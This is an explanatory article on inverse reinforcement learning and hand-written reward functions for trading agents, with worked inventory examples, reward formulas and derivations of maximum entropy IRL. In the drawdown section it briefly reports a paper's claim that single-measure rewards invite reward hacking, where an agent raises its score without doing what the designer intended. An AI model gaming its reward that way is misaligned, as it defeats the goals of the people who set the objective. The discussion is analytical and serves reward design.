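# Learning trading rewards from expert records and feedback with inverse reinforcement learning

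## What does it mean to learn a reward from trading records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A designer usually supplies the reward function, the rule that scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded actions. The "expert" may be a fund manager, a firm's trading algorithm, a fixed rule or a simulated agent, and may not trade well.

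Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing in finance because there is plenty of observed behaviour but few explicit statements of what people are trying to maximise, as Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers. But Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls the approach "not obviously sensible for finance", where costs and rewards already refer to real things.

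### Trading as a decision process

Researchers usually model trading as a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes someone making a series of choices while the world changes, partly by chance and partly in response to those choices. For example, a trader in one stock might be able to buy one unit, hold, or sell one unit at each step, and might dislike carrying a large inventory.

The state is everything relevant at the moment of choice: the price, the units held, the cash left and the number of steps before the close. Real systems add more, and Halperin and colleagues list order-book depth, volatility and news sentiment among the candidates. The action is the trade or, on an exchange, the order with its price and size. The dynamics are the rules and probabilities that determine how one state turns into the next. Buying a unit adds it to the inventory and deducts its price and a fee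 from cash. The price moves at random, and a big enough order can also move it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If prices have momentum, a designer can often preserve this property by including recent price moves in the state.

The reward in the example is the expected gain on the units held, less the fee, less a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory:

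r = g·n − f·|a| − λ·n²

Here n is the inventory after the trade, a is the trade (+1, 0 or −1), g is the price rise the trader expects over the next step, f is the fee, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the trader dislikes inventory. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses a quadratic inventory penalty for a simulated market maker, a trader who quotes prices for both buying and selling. Suppose g is $4, f is $1.50 and λ is 1. Before fees, each step then pays:

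| Units held | Expected gain | Inventory penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Two units is the best inventory to have, but the trader must pay a fee to get there, so whether it is worth the fee depends on how long the trader can benefit from it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the trader uses to choose an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards.

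The forward problem takes the reward as given and looks for the policy with the highest value. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) }

In words, the best value available today is the largest sum, over the possible actions, of today's reward and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the trader has one unit. With one step left, buying gives 4 − 1.50 = 2.50 and holding gives 3, so the trader holds. With two steps left, buying and then holding gives 2.50 + 4γ, while holding twice gives 3 + 3γ, so buying first is better if γ is above 0.5. The state should therefore include the time left, because the best action can change with it even when inventory and price are the same.

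Real problems are too big to solve by hand, and the agent may have no model of the dynamics. Halperin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Ritter trained an agent on a simulated price that tended to drift back to a fixed level. The agent was given neither this fact nor the trading costs. After ten million training steps, it traded profitably over 5,000 new periods, although at high prices its preferred trade flipped back and forth, a sign of estimation error. Ritter had written the reward himself, as the change in wealth minus a penalty on the squared difference between that change and its average.

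### The inverse problem

Now suppose an observer doesn't know λ, but knows the expected gain, the fee, the form of the penalty and that γ is 1. The observer watches the trader act twice, and the trader has one unit each time. The trader buys with two steps left and holds with one step left.

Buying with two steps left beats holding only if 2(8 − 4λ) − 1.50 is more than 2(4 − λ), which requires λ below about 1.08. Holding with one step left beats buying only if 4 − λ is more than 8 − 4λ − 1.50, which requires λ above about 0.83. The two recorded choices therefore show that λ, the trader's dislike of inventory, is between about 0.83 and 1.08, and its true value is 1. Choices at other inventories and prices would narrow the range.

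Parr's doubt is also somewhat weaker here. We know without IRL that traders want profit, but not how much profit a trader would give up to avoid a large position, which is the tradeoff λ measures.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the general problem in the same terms, as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) in an MDP whose reward function is missing. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and methods such as maximum entropy IRL differ in how they choose the best one. The definition assumes that the expert follows an optimal policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes only that the expert tries to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

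Even the weaker assumption of near-optimality is hard to justify in markets. Halperin and colleagues consider it reasonable in robotics but "hardly appropriate in finance", where a strategy can be optimal only relative to some benchmark. A recovered reward (one inferred from data) is therefore best read as a description of the trader's behaviour. The trader acted roughly as if maximising it, but may not have done so well, and the goal may not have been worth pursuing.

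### How IRL differs from copying and from rating

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to trade like the expert without inferring a reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, then fits a policy by supervised learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't require assuming the actions were optimal. Cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn to act as the expert does, with or without a reward. It can fail when conditions change. Suppose the exchange doubles the fee to $3. A clone that learned "one unit, two steps left: buy" keeps buying. An agent that has the reward function can recalculate, and holding is now the better choice for every λ between 0.83 and 1.08. Abbeel and Ng had this in mind when they called the reward function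 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The advantage depends on having inferred the right reward. Halperin and colleagues add that IRL often works better than imitation, but they cite a textbook for this, not a comparison on trading data. If market conditions don't change and the records cover them well, cloning may be enough.

A reward model fitted to rankings or ratings learns from someone's judgement of behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Halperin and colleagues suggest that a portfolio manager could rank several trade proposals from an agent, and that a function fitted to those rankings could then stand in for the manager's judgement during training. In the running example, suppose the manager prefers holding two units for an expected gain of $8 to holding four for $16. Ignoring fees, that ranking implies 8 − 4λ > 16 − 16λ, so λ is above 0.67. This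 is the manager's λ, and the trader's may be quite different. The method does not require anyone to have traded well, since a ranking of two bad days is still informative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that comparisons determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level, so adding ten points to every trading day would leave all the rankings unchanged. The distinction from IRL is not sharp in practice, and Halperin and colleagues classify one method that learns from ranked trajectories as IRL.

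### Where the idea came from

Economists worked on a version of this problem first. Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, beginning in 1938, treated a consumer's purchases as evidence of what the consumer prefers. Rawat and Rust trace the later steps. Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices gave each option a random component, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in which each action affects later options, an approach that became known as dynamic discrete choice. Control engineers also had a version of the problem, which Rudolf Kalman posed in 1964 by asking when a control rule is optimal for some cost function.

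In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three methods. Two require the expert's entire policy, one for small problems where the reward fits in a table and one for large problems where it is a weighted sum of chosen features. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the only one of these inputs that trading records can supply.

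Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted rewards so they could build agents that could do the task, while economists wanted them so they could predict responses to unprecedented changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated the cut. Despite these different aims, the mathematics converged, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two literatures with "almost identical probabilistic structure but completely different vocabularies".

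Dynamic discrete choice and IRL still differ in how they explain inconsistent actions. In an MDP with a known state, one action is generally best, so a rational trader should do the same thing every time the same state recurs, but recorded traders don't. Economists using dynamic discrete choice attribute the variation to something the person saw and the observer did not. IRL commonly treats it as part of the policy, by rewarding randomness directly. The economists' explanation seems more natural for trading, because much of what drives a trade is never recorded.

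### What the records hold and what they leave out

Each type of trading record turns into trajectories differently. Exchange data can show every order sent to the limit order book (the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price), including orders later cancelled. Fills show only completed trades. If the trader in the example offers to buy slightly below the market and nobody sells, the order record shows an attempt to buy, while an observer with only the fills would record a hold. Fund holdings are coarser still, because the observer has to infer trades from the difference between two month-end snapshots and can't see a position that the manager opened and closed within the month. Cash-flow records show when clients paid money in or took it out, which helps distinguish sales the manager chose from those forced by withdrawals.

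Russell's statement of the problem includes the agent's sensory inputs, which trading records mostly lack. The most important missing input is the trader's forecast. In the worked example, the observer knew that the trader expected a gain of $4 a step. If the trader had expected $6 instead, the same two choices would put λ between 1.50 and 1.75, well outside the earlier range. A cautious trader with a bullish forecast can therefore leave the same records as a bolder trader with a modest one.

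When the goal is clear, an observer can infer beliefs from behavior instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers could safely assume that servers want to win the game, and so inferred what servers believed about their own serves. An observer of traders knows neither their goals nor their beliefs, and usually assumes rational expectations, meaning that traders' beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that never model the dynamics make the same assumption implicitly. This assumption is strong for markets, where many trades happen because the two sides disagree about the price.

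Private information makes this worse. Traders see only part of the market. Halperin and colleagues give the example of hidden orders, which a trader can only form a belief about and update as trades arrive. The observer sees neither the hidden orders nor the trader's belief.

Mandates and constraints can also be mistaken for preferences. A trader whose inventory never exceeds two units may have a λ of 1, or may not mind inventory at all but work under a two-unit limit. IRL would attribute the limit's effect to an aversion to inventory, and an agent trained on the learned reward would stay cautious after the firm had lifted the limit. An observer who has the mandate can prevent this by removing the forbidden trades from the set of actions, and can add recorded withdrawals to the state. Forecasts are harder to account for, because the observer has to guess them unless the desk logged them at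 the time.

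## What goes wrong when a trading reward is written by hand?

If investors can say what they want, a designer can write the reward function directly instead of inferring it. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, gives the general form as a weighted sum that adds return and regulatory compliance and subtracts risk and trading costs. The designer chooses the formula and weight for each term, and small differences in either can change how the agent trades.

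### Profit and log return

The simplest reward is profit per step. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), consider a trader who is always long one unit (+1), short one unit (−1) or out of the market (0). Leaving out interest, the profit is

R = F·(price change) − δ·|change in position|

where F is the position held over the step and δ is the cost of trading one unit. They consider this natural for a trader who doesn't care about risk, but most investors do care. If the agent can also choose its size, expected profit grows in proportion to the position, so an agent that expects any gain after costs should take the largest position its limits allow.

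Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, saw something like this in a simulated limit order book, which they rebuilt from eight months of data on ten stocks. A market maker's job is to earn the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. With profit as the reward, their agents instead built up large one-sided inventories and bet on price moves. The remedy was to shrink the reward for gains on inventory while leaving losses at full size:

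r = profit − max(0, η · inventory · price change)

Here η sets how much of the gain to remove. In HSBC shares, the average daily result went from a loss of 124,500 market spreads to a gain of 138,800, and the standard deviation fell from about 1.55 million to 106,000. In Santander shares, the average profit fell by 85%, but the standard deviation fell by 95%. Shrinking gains and losses equally made the basic agent's problems worse.

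When the agent gets credit for a profit also matters. The 2020 paper *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* compares seven rewards for trading Bitcoin and finds that each produces a different trading style. Agents rewarded for unrealised profit, the paper gain on open positions, traded constantly and lost money to fees. All twelve of their runs with regular time steps lost between 12% and 57% in about a month. Agents rewarded for changes in realised profit, which arrives only when a trade closes, held positions for long periods regardless of large gains or losses. All twelve of their time-step runs also lost money. The best run in the paper returned 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for buying and holding Bitcoin, but ten of the twelve time-step runs with the same reward lost money.

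*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) includes log return among its rewards:

r = ln(wealth now / wealth one step ago)

Log returns add up over time to the log of total growth, which suits an algorithm that maximises a sum. They also introduce some risk aversion, because ln(1 + R) is roughly R − ½R² when returns are small. But the ½ is fixed, and many investors would want more caution than it provides.

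### Penalising variance

A designer can set the level of caution directly by subtracting a risk penalty:

reward = mean return − φ · variance

The weight φ (phi) measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Halperin and colleagues point out that a variance penalty applies to gains as well as losses. Variance is also hard to calculate at each step because it describes a whole distribution and a step produces only one return, so designers sometimes penalise the squared return instead.

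Suppose an asset has a mean return of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, cash earns nothing, and φ is 1. Let u be the fraction of wealth in the asset. Penalising variance means maximising 0.05u − 0.04u², which gives u = 0.625. The average squared return is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425, so penalising that instead means maximising 0.05u − 0.0425u², which gives u = 0.588.

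| Reward | Fraction of wealth in the asset |
|---|---|
| Profit | As much as the limits allow |
| Log return (approximation above) | 1.18, so the agent borrows |
| Return minus variance | 0.625 |
| Return minus squared return | 0.588 |

The squared return counts the expected gain as risk, so the agent invests about 6% less than the investor wants. The error grows as the opportunity improves. If the mean return were as large as the standard deviation, the agent would invest half the right amount. The error almost disappears with daily returns because their mean is usually tiny compared with their standard deviation. Ritter's reward in the simulation described earlier avoided this error by subtracting the average change in wealth before squaring.

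### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. It judges a whole period, but a learning agent benefits from feedback at every step. Moody and Saffell therefore used the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how the latest return R changes a running Sharpe ratio:

D = [B·(R − A) − ½·A·(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

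A is a running average of past returns and B is a running average of past squared returns. When A is positive, the first term rewards an above-average return and the second penalises a large return in either direction. Moody and Saffell trained agents to trade the S&P 500 index against Treasury bills. From 1970 to 1994, trading by the agents' majority vote earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 after costs, compared with 0.34 for holding the index.

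Oddly, the formula can reward a larger gain less than a smaller one. If monthly returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 4%, the reward peaks at a return of 17%, and a gain of 30% earns the same reward as a gain of 4%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* also tries a version that counts only negative returns as risk.

The Sharpe ratio also doesn't indicate how large a position to take. In the example above, any positive position u has a mean return of 0.05u and a standard deviation of 0.20u, so the ratio is always 0.25. This may help explain why the Sharpe-based reward in *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) did not make the agents more risk-averse, although it improved performance. The paper's own hypothesis is that the ratio helped mainly by putting rewards on a common scale.

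Finally, the differential Sharpe ratio is an approximation. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) notes that an agent trained on it has a somewhat different objective from the true Sharpe ratio. The paper proposes an algorithm that tracks summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the rewards, and calculates the desired measure from them. In the Bitcoin experiments, some agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio learned stable strategies and others learned nothing.

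### Penalising drawdown and turnover

Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak, as a fraction of that peak. Some designers penalise its level and others penalise only new falls.

*Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) subtracts 0.1 times the squared drawdown from the reward at every step. The agent is therefore penalized for an old loss until the portfolio recovers, which can encourage it to take risks to get back to the peak. The weights are also hard to judge by eye. The paper multiplies the return term by 0.0001, so under the printed formula the penalty for a 1% drawdown is ten times the reward for a 1% gain, and it applies again every day the drawdown lasts.

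*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) instead penalizes the square of the increase in drawdown since the previous step. This stops penalizing old losses, but it penalizes slow losses only lightly. Ten successive increases of one percentage point receive a tenth of the total penalty for a single increase of ten points.

With any risk penalty, an agent can score well by trading very little. *PPO-HRAP* (2026), which penalises both drawdown and turnover, keeps a separate return term so that the agent doesn't just hold cash. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), an agent with too large a risk penalty quoted buy and sell prices so far apart that it stopped trading. The paper found workable weights by trial and error.

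A turnover penalty lowers the agent's reward when it changes its portfolio. If the penalty exceeds the real cost of trading, the agent keeps positions it should sell, and if it is too small, the agent trades too much. The penalty also makes the reward depend on past allocations, as *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) points out, so the agent needs its current holdings as an input.

Even a realistic fee in the reward can have unwanted effects. *AllocFlow* (2026) trained the same portfolio agent with several rewards. The agent trained with a Sharpe ratio reward had a maximum drawdown of 12.8%. Adding fees to that reward cut turnover by about a third but roughly doubled the maximum drawdown, to 26.0%. Replacing the Sharpe ratio with cumulative return raised the annual return from 51% to 61% and the maximum drawdown from 12.8% to 16.8%. The agent trained with a reward labelled "risk-adjusted return" lost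 money.

*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) argues that rewarding an agent on a single measure encourages reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. The paper combines several measures instead. This may prevent some reward hacking, but it gives the designer more weights to choose.

### Separating a wrong reward from poor learning

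If a trained agent trades badly, the reward may be wrong or the agent may have learned poorly from it. A backtest, which simulates a strategy on past prices, doesn't show which. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that distinguishes the two causes.

The investor wants final wealth to have a high mean and a low variance. For each time and market state, the audit examines the one-step deviation gain, which is how much the investor could gain by changing the agent's next action and keeping its later policy the same. The target is an equilibrium policy, for which this gain is zero everywhere. This policy may differ from the plan that is best at the outset, because an investor who dislikes variance may no longer want to follow that plan later.

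The audit puts an upper limit on the gain by adding up three kinds of error:

- Actor error means that the agent's action isn't the best one under the reward it trained on.
- Reward error means that the training reward favours different actions from the investor's objective.
- Critic error means that the agent's estimates of future gains are wrong in a way that could affect its actions. Overestimating every state's future gain by $100 is harmless, but doing so only in rising markets is not.

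A small actor error does not by itself guarantee good performance on the investor's objective. In one constructed case, the agent's own estimates showed no room for improvement, but changing a single action would have raised that objective by 0.103.

The main experiments tested a myopic reward, which penalises the variance of each step separately. This mismeasures risk when returns are related over time. If a good return today usually comes with good opportunities tomorrow, today's position adds more than its own variance to the variance of final wealth. If a good return today usually comes with worse opportunities tomorrow, the position is partly a hedge. The corrected reward includes the covariance between today's return and tomorrow's opportunities, and the agent estimates this covariance from samples.

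Tavakoli and colleagues simulated nine markets that switch between two visible regimes, combining three levels of persistence with three horizons. They trained agents on a myopic reward and a corrected one, using twenty random seeds and the same data and starting weights for both. Compared with the myopic reward, the corrected one reduced the distance from the equilibrium policy by 59.2% and the maximum one-step deviation gain by 81.4%. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the reductions were 33.3% and 49.8% in two markets with ten seeds.

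A simpler experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. When the number of samples for each time and state rose from 128 to 8,192, the corrected agent's distance from equilibrium fell from 1.44 to 0.16, while the myopic agent's fell only from 1.50 to 0.59. More data reduced the learning error but didn't correct for the missing covariance.

The audit needs a lot of data. Even with 786,432 fresh observations per policy, its upper limit on the maximum gain averaged 0.0049, more than five times the true average of 0.0009. A firm willing to tolerate a gain of 0.001 could not have approved the first policy tested, although that policy's true gain was only 0.0005. The guarantee also requires independent observations, so it doesn't cover an ordinary price history.

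The test on real prices was a separate, one-period problem and did not use the trained agents. It covered 432 months, from January 1990 to December 2025, with portfolios of 10, 30 or 49 US industries and seven ways of estimating how their returns vary together. The calibrated reward corrected the squared-return penalty and scaled trading costs to match. In all 21 combinations, it led to almost exactly the portfolio that was optimal under the stated mean–variance objective, given the estimates.

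But in all 21 combinations, the calibrated reward did worse than the uncorrected one on realised mean return minus the variance penalty. With ten industries, their Sharpe ratios were 0.570 and 0.573, while minimising variance alone gave 0.645. This is probably because the previous ten years' average returns were poor forecasts, and minimising variance didn't use them. Even with a reward recovered perfectly from an expert's records, an agent would still need good forecasts to profit.

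### The case for writing rewards by hand

Designers can find many of these faults because they can read the formulas. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) logs every component of the reward at every step, so a designer can also check how much fees, drawdown and other terms contributed to the score. It keeps profit as the main term and adds penalties gradually, because extra terms can change which policy is best. A neural network that predicts reward is usually much harder to inspect.

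Mandates are also often explicit. If a fund's contract limits its drawdown or names a benchmark, inferring those requirements from past trades adds work and a chance of error.

A designer who knows the objective can sometimes correct the reward with algebra. In the earlier example, multiplying φ by 0.04/0.0425, or about 0.94, restores the correct position of 0.625. If the reward includes trading costs, the designer must scale those down too, or the agent will trade too little. But Tavakoli and colleagues prove that when cash earns interest, no constant penalty weight can make a reward based on squared wealth changes produce the equilibrium policy over several periods.

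Language models can take over some of the manual work. In *GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes code for market features and rewards, while a separate PPO agent does the trading. The base reward is portfolio return after costs minus a penalty on squared drawdown. The language model adds its own term and selects rules from a library covering risks such as turnover and concentration. GIFT trains an agent on each candidate, gives the language model feedback for revisions, and freezes the best version before the test period.

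Wu and colleagues tested GIFT on portfolios of five US stocks and cash, in six half-year windows between December 2020 and December 2023. In both technology and healthcare, GIFT had a higher Sharpe ratio than PPO with the original features and reward in all six windows. The smallest gap was 4.23 against 4.22, and the largest was 2.38 against 1.22. In the first energy window, GIFT earned less, 23.9% against 40.3%, but had a smaller drawdown. The main comparison changed the features and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. GIFT saves work on the formula, but people still have to write the library and decide how to score the candidates, and it doesn't discover what a particular investor wants.

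Learning a reward from records leaves some of the same choices to the designer. In the inventory example, the observer could estimate λ only after assuming that the penalty grew with the square of inventory. If the trader actually disliked drawdowns, the method might still return a value for λ, but that value would describe the wrong preference. Halperin and colleagues describe a more flexible method, based on Gaussian processes, that doesn't fix the formula in advance. It typically assumes that the reward varies smoothly, and the designer has to choose which features of the market and portfolio the reward can depend on. The designer also has to decide who counts as an expert, and picking the funds with the highest returns assumes that return is what matters.

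## How can a reward be worked out from a trader's choices?

Suppose an observer has a trader's records, a model of the dynamics and a list of features the reward might depend on, such as expected gain and squared inventory. The observer still has to find the weights on those features that best explain the trades. The methods below are ordered by the problems they solve, which differs slightly from their order of publication.

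### Treating each choice as an inequality

The simplest approach assumes that every recorded action was at least as good as its alternatives. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's version for a reward that depends only on the state. The current state's reward is then the same whatever the trader does, so the only thing that matters is where each action leads. The expert's action x* is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative x,

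expected V(next state after x*) ≥ expected V(next state after x)

where V is the value of following the expert's policy. For a known policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The inventory example used the same idea when two recorded choices put λ, the trader's dislike of inventory, between 0.83 and 1.08.

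A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because it makes every action equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore adds a margin rule, which picks the reward that maximises the gap between the value of the expert's action and that of the second-best action, summed over all states. It also caps the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would otherwise double the gap. It then subtracts from the total gap a penalty on the rewards' absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero. The designer sets the strength of this penalty, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

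The margin rule is an assumption, and other reasonable rules give different answers. In the inventory example, the gaps for the two choices are 6.5 − 6λ and 3λ − 2.5. Their total is 4 − 3λ, so maximising it gives the lowest permitted value, λ = 0.83. Maximising the smaller of the two gaps instead gives λ = 1.

Inconsistent traders are a bigger problem. If the trader bought on Monday and held on Tuesday in the same state with two steps left, both actions can be optimal only if λ is exactly 1.08. Another such pair of choices at a different inventory would usually rule out every λ. *IRL in Partially Observable Environments* extends Ng and Russell's method to agents who see only part of the state, as traders do, but still assumes they act optimally.

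### Matching average behaviour

Abbeel and Ng compare an agent with the expert by their feature totals rather than their individual actions. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. An agent can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, even if the expert's reward is unknown.

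Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is small enough. The agent can then pick one policy from the collection at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's.

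In a driving simulator, a researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, and for the style that hit cars it put a positive weight on collisions. It would likewise put a positive weight on bad trades if it learned from a trader who liked them.

The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than two minutes of driving provides. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 5% of the maximum possible value, the formula requires about 21,000 trajectories for 95% confidence of success. This is a worst-case figure, but no fund's monthly holdings could supply close to that many trajectories.

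Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the expert's reward. It produces a series of candidate weights, and an observer who wants one reward has to choose among them. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, studied simulated soldiers in a combat game and chose the candidate whose best policy came closest to the soldiers' behaviour.

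Different behaviour can also produce the same averages. Suppose one trader holds zero units half the time and two units the other half. Another holds zero units a third of the time, one unit half the time and three units a sixth of the time. Both have an average inventory of 1 and an average squared inventory of 2. If the first trader has a two-unit limit, an agent that matched these averages could still learn to break it.

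### Turning choices into odds

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with both inconsistency and ambiguity. Its method picks the most random way of behaving that matches the expert's average features, on the grounds that any other choice would assume preferences that the records don't support.

The mathematics is short for a single decision. Let P(x) be the probability of action x and φ(x) its features. The aim is to maximise the entropy, −Σ P(x) ln P(x), subject to two constraints: the average features must match the records, and the probabilities must add up to one. With a multiplier θ for each feature and another multiplier, μ, for the sum of the probabilities, the derivative for each action must be zero:

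−ln P(x) − 1 + θ·φ(x) + μ = 0

So P(x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x)). The multipliers θ, introduced only to enforce the matching, now act as reward weights. Each extra unit of reward makes an action about 2.7 times as likely, so the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the trader makes it.

Here is an example with the reward

r = a × expected gain − b × inventory²

The expected gain is for the whole position, measured in ticks (the smallest price step). Inventory is the number of units held after the trade. The unknown weights are a and b. The trader can buy one unit or hold, and there are no fees. The price is expected to rise by one tick.

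| Inventory before the choice | Reward for buying | Reward for holding | Odds in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no units) | a − b | 0 | 3 to 1 for buying |
| Long one unit | 2a − 4b | a − b | 2 to 1 for holding |

Under the exponential rule, the log of the odds equals the difference in reward:

a − b = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

3b − a = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Adding the two equations gives 2b ≈ 1.79, so b ≈ 0.90 and a ≈ 1.99.

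The weights can now predict a choice that isn't in the records. Suppose the trader is long one unit and expects a rise of two ticks. Buying earns 4a − 4b and holding earns 2a − b. The difference is 2a − 3b ≈ 1.30, and exp(1.30) ≈ 3.7, so the model predicts odds of about 3.7 to 1 for buying over holding.

The ratio b/a, about 0.45 ticks, measures the trader's dislike of inventory and plays the same role as λ. The overall size of a and b measures how consistent the trader's choices are, so a more careless trader with the same preferences would have smaller values of both.

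The predicted odds are less precise than they look. If each row of the table came from 100 recorded choices, their 95% confidence interval would be about 1.8 to 7.5.

The exponential rule's predictions also depend on how the observer divides up the actions. Suppose the observer splits "buy" into a market order and a limit order, each with the same reward as the original action. The predicted odds of a flat trader buying would double from 3:1 to 6:1, even though the trader and the weights haven't changed. The observer therefore has to decide carefully what counts as a separate action.

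### When future rewards count

The example assumes that the trader cares only about the next step. Suppose instead that a trader with the same weights has two steps left, expects one tick on each and still can't sell. When long one unit, this trader favours holding by about 5.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, because an extra unit would be a burden for two steps. An observer who applied the one-step equations to this trader's choices would estimate b as 1.46 instead of 0.90. If the trader could also sell, the odds would be only about 2.4 to 1, because the trader could easily undo a purchase. The observer therefore has to know how far ahead the trader looks and what the trader can do later.

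Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version. It replaces the immediate reward with a soft value that includes the future:

Q(s, x) = r(s, x) + γ · expected V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, x), summing over the actions x

P(x | s) = exp(Q(s, x) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action x in state s, and V is the value of being in state s. At the last step, Q equals the reward. Q and V follow the Bellman equations with a "soft" maximum, which is slightly higher than the value of the best action. If two actions have Q values of 3 and 0, V is 3.05. If both values are 3, V is 3.69. The extra amount is a bonus for randomness, which allows for the trader's occasional mistakes in the model.

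The next step is to find the weights that make the records most probable. Counting each later choice a little less, in line with the discount factor, the log-likelihood is

L = average over trajectories of Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, xₜ) − V(sₜ)] + constant

The constant contains the probabilities of the recorded market moves, which don't depend on the reward weights. Replacing Q with its definition makes all the values after the first cancel out, leaving

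L = average over trajectories of [Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, xₜ) − V(s₀)] + constant

This cancellation requires the market moves in the records to follow the assumed dynamics on average. Gleave and Toyer consider that reasonable for large datasets, but a few months of trading during an unusual rally might not meet this condition.

With a linear reward, the derivative of the first term with respect to the weights is the average discounted feature total in the records. For the second term, the derivative of V averages over the actions the model might take:

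∇V(s) = Σ P(x | s) · [φ(s, x) + γ · expected ∇V(s′)]

Applying this equation again at each later step gives the feature totals that the model's own policy would produce on average. The gradient is therefore

∇L = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

In the one-step example, suppose the observer starts with a and b at zero. The model then buys half the time, which gives an average inventory of 1.00 and an average squared inventory of 1.50 across the two rows. In the records, these averages are 1.04 and 1.38. The first update raises a slightly and b by three times as much, because the real trader avoided large positions more than the model did. When the model's averages match those in the records, the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

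The full algorithm, combining Gleave and Toyer's version with the forward pass that Ziebart and colleagues used, is:

1. Choose the features and starting weights, and calculate the observed feature totals from the records.
2. Work backwards from the last step, calculating Q and V in every state.
3. Convert Q and V into action probabilities.
4. Work forwards from the recorded starting states, using the action probabilities and the dynamics to calculate how often the model expects to visit each state.
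5. Multiply those visits by the features to get the expected feature totals.
6. Change each weight in proportion to the observed total minus the expected total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the totals match.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on the market dynamics. If the market model overstates how easily a trader can sell, step 2 will undervalue caution about inventory. The weights will then have to compensate, so an error in the market model can be mistaken for a trader's preference.

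The normalising sum takes the most computation. It turns rewards into probabilities by adding up exp(reward) over everything the trader could have done. With three actions and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of actions, even before counting different price moves. The backward pass avoids listing them by combining all the paths that reach the same state. But it still has to visit every state, and ten market variables with ten levels each make ten billion states. It also has to be rerun whenever the weights change. G-learning IRL reduces the computation for portfolios by using a quadratic reward, and adversarial methods learn from samples instead of calculating the full sum.

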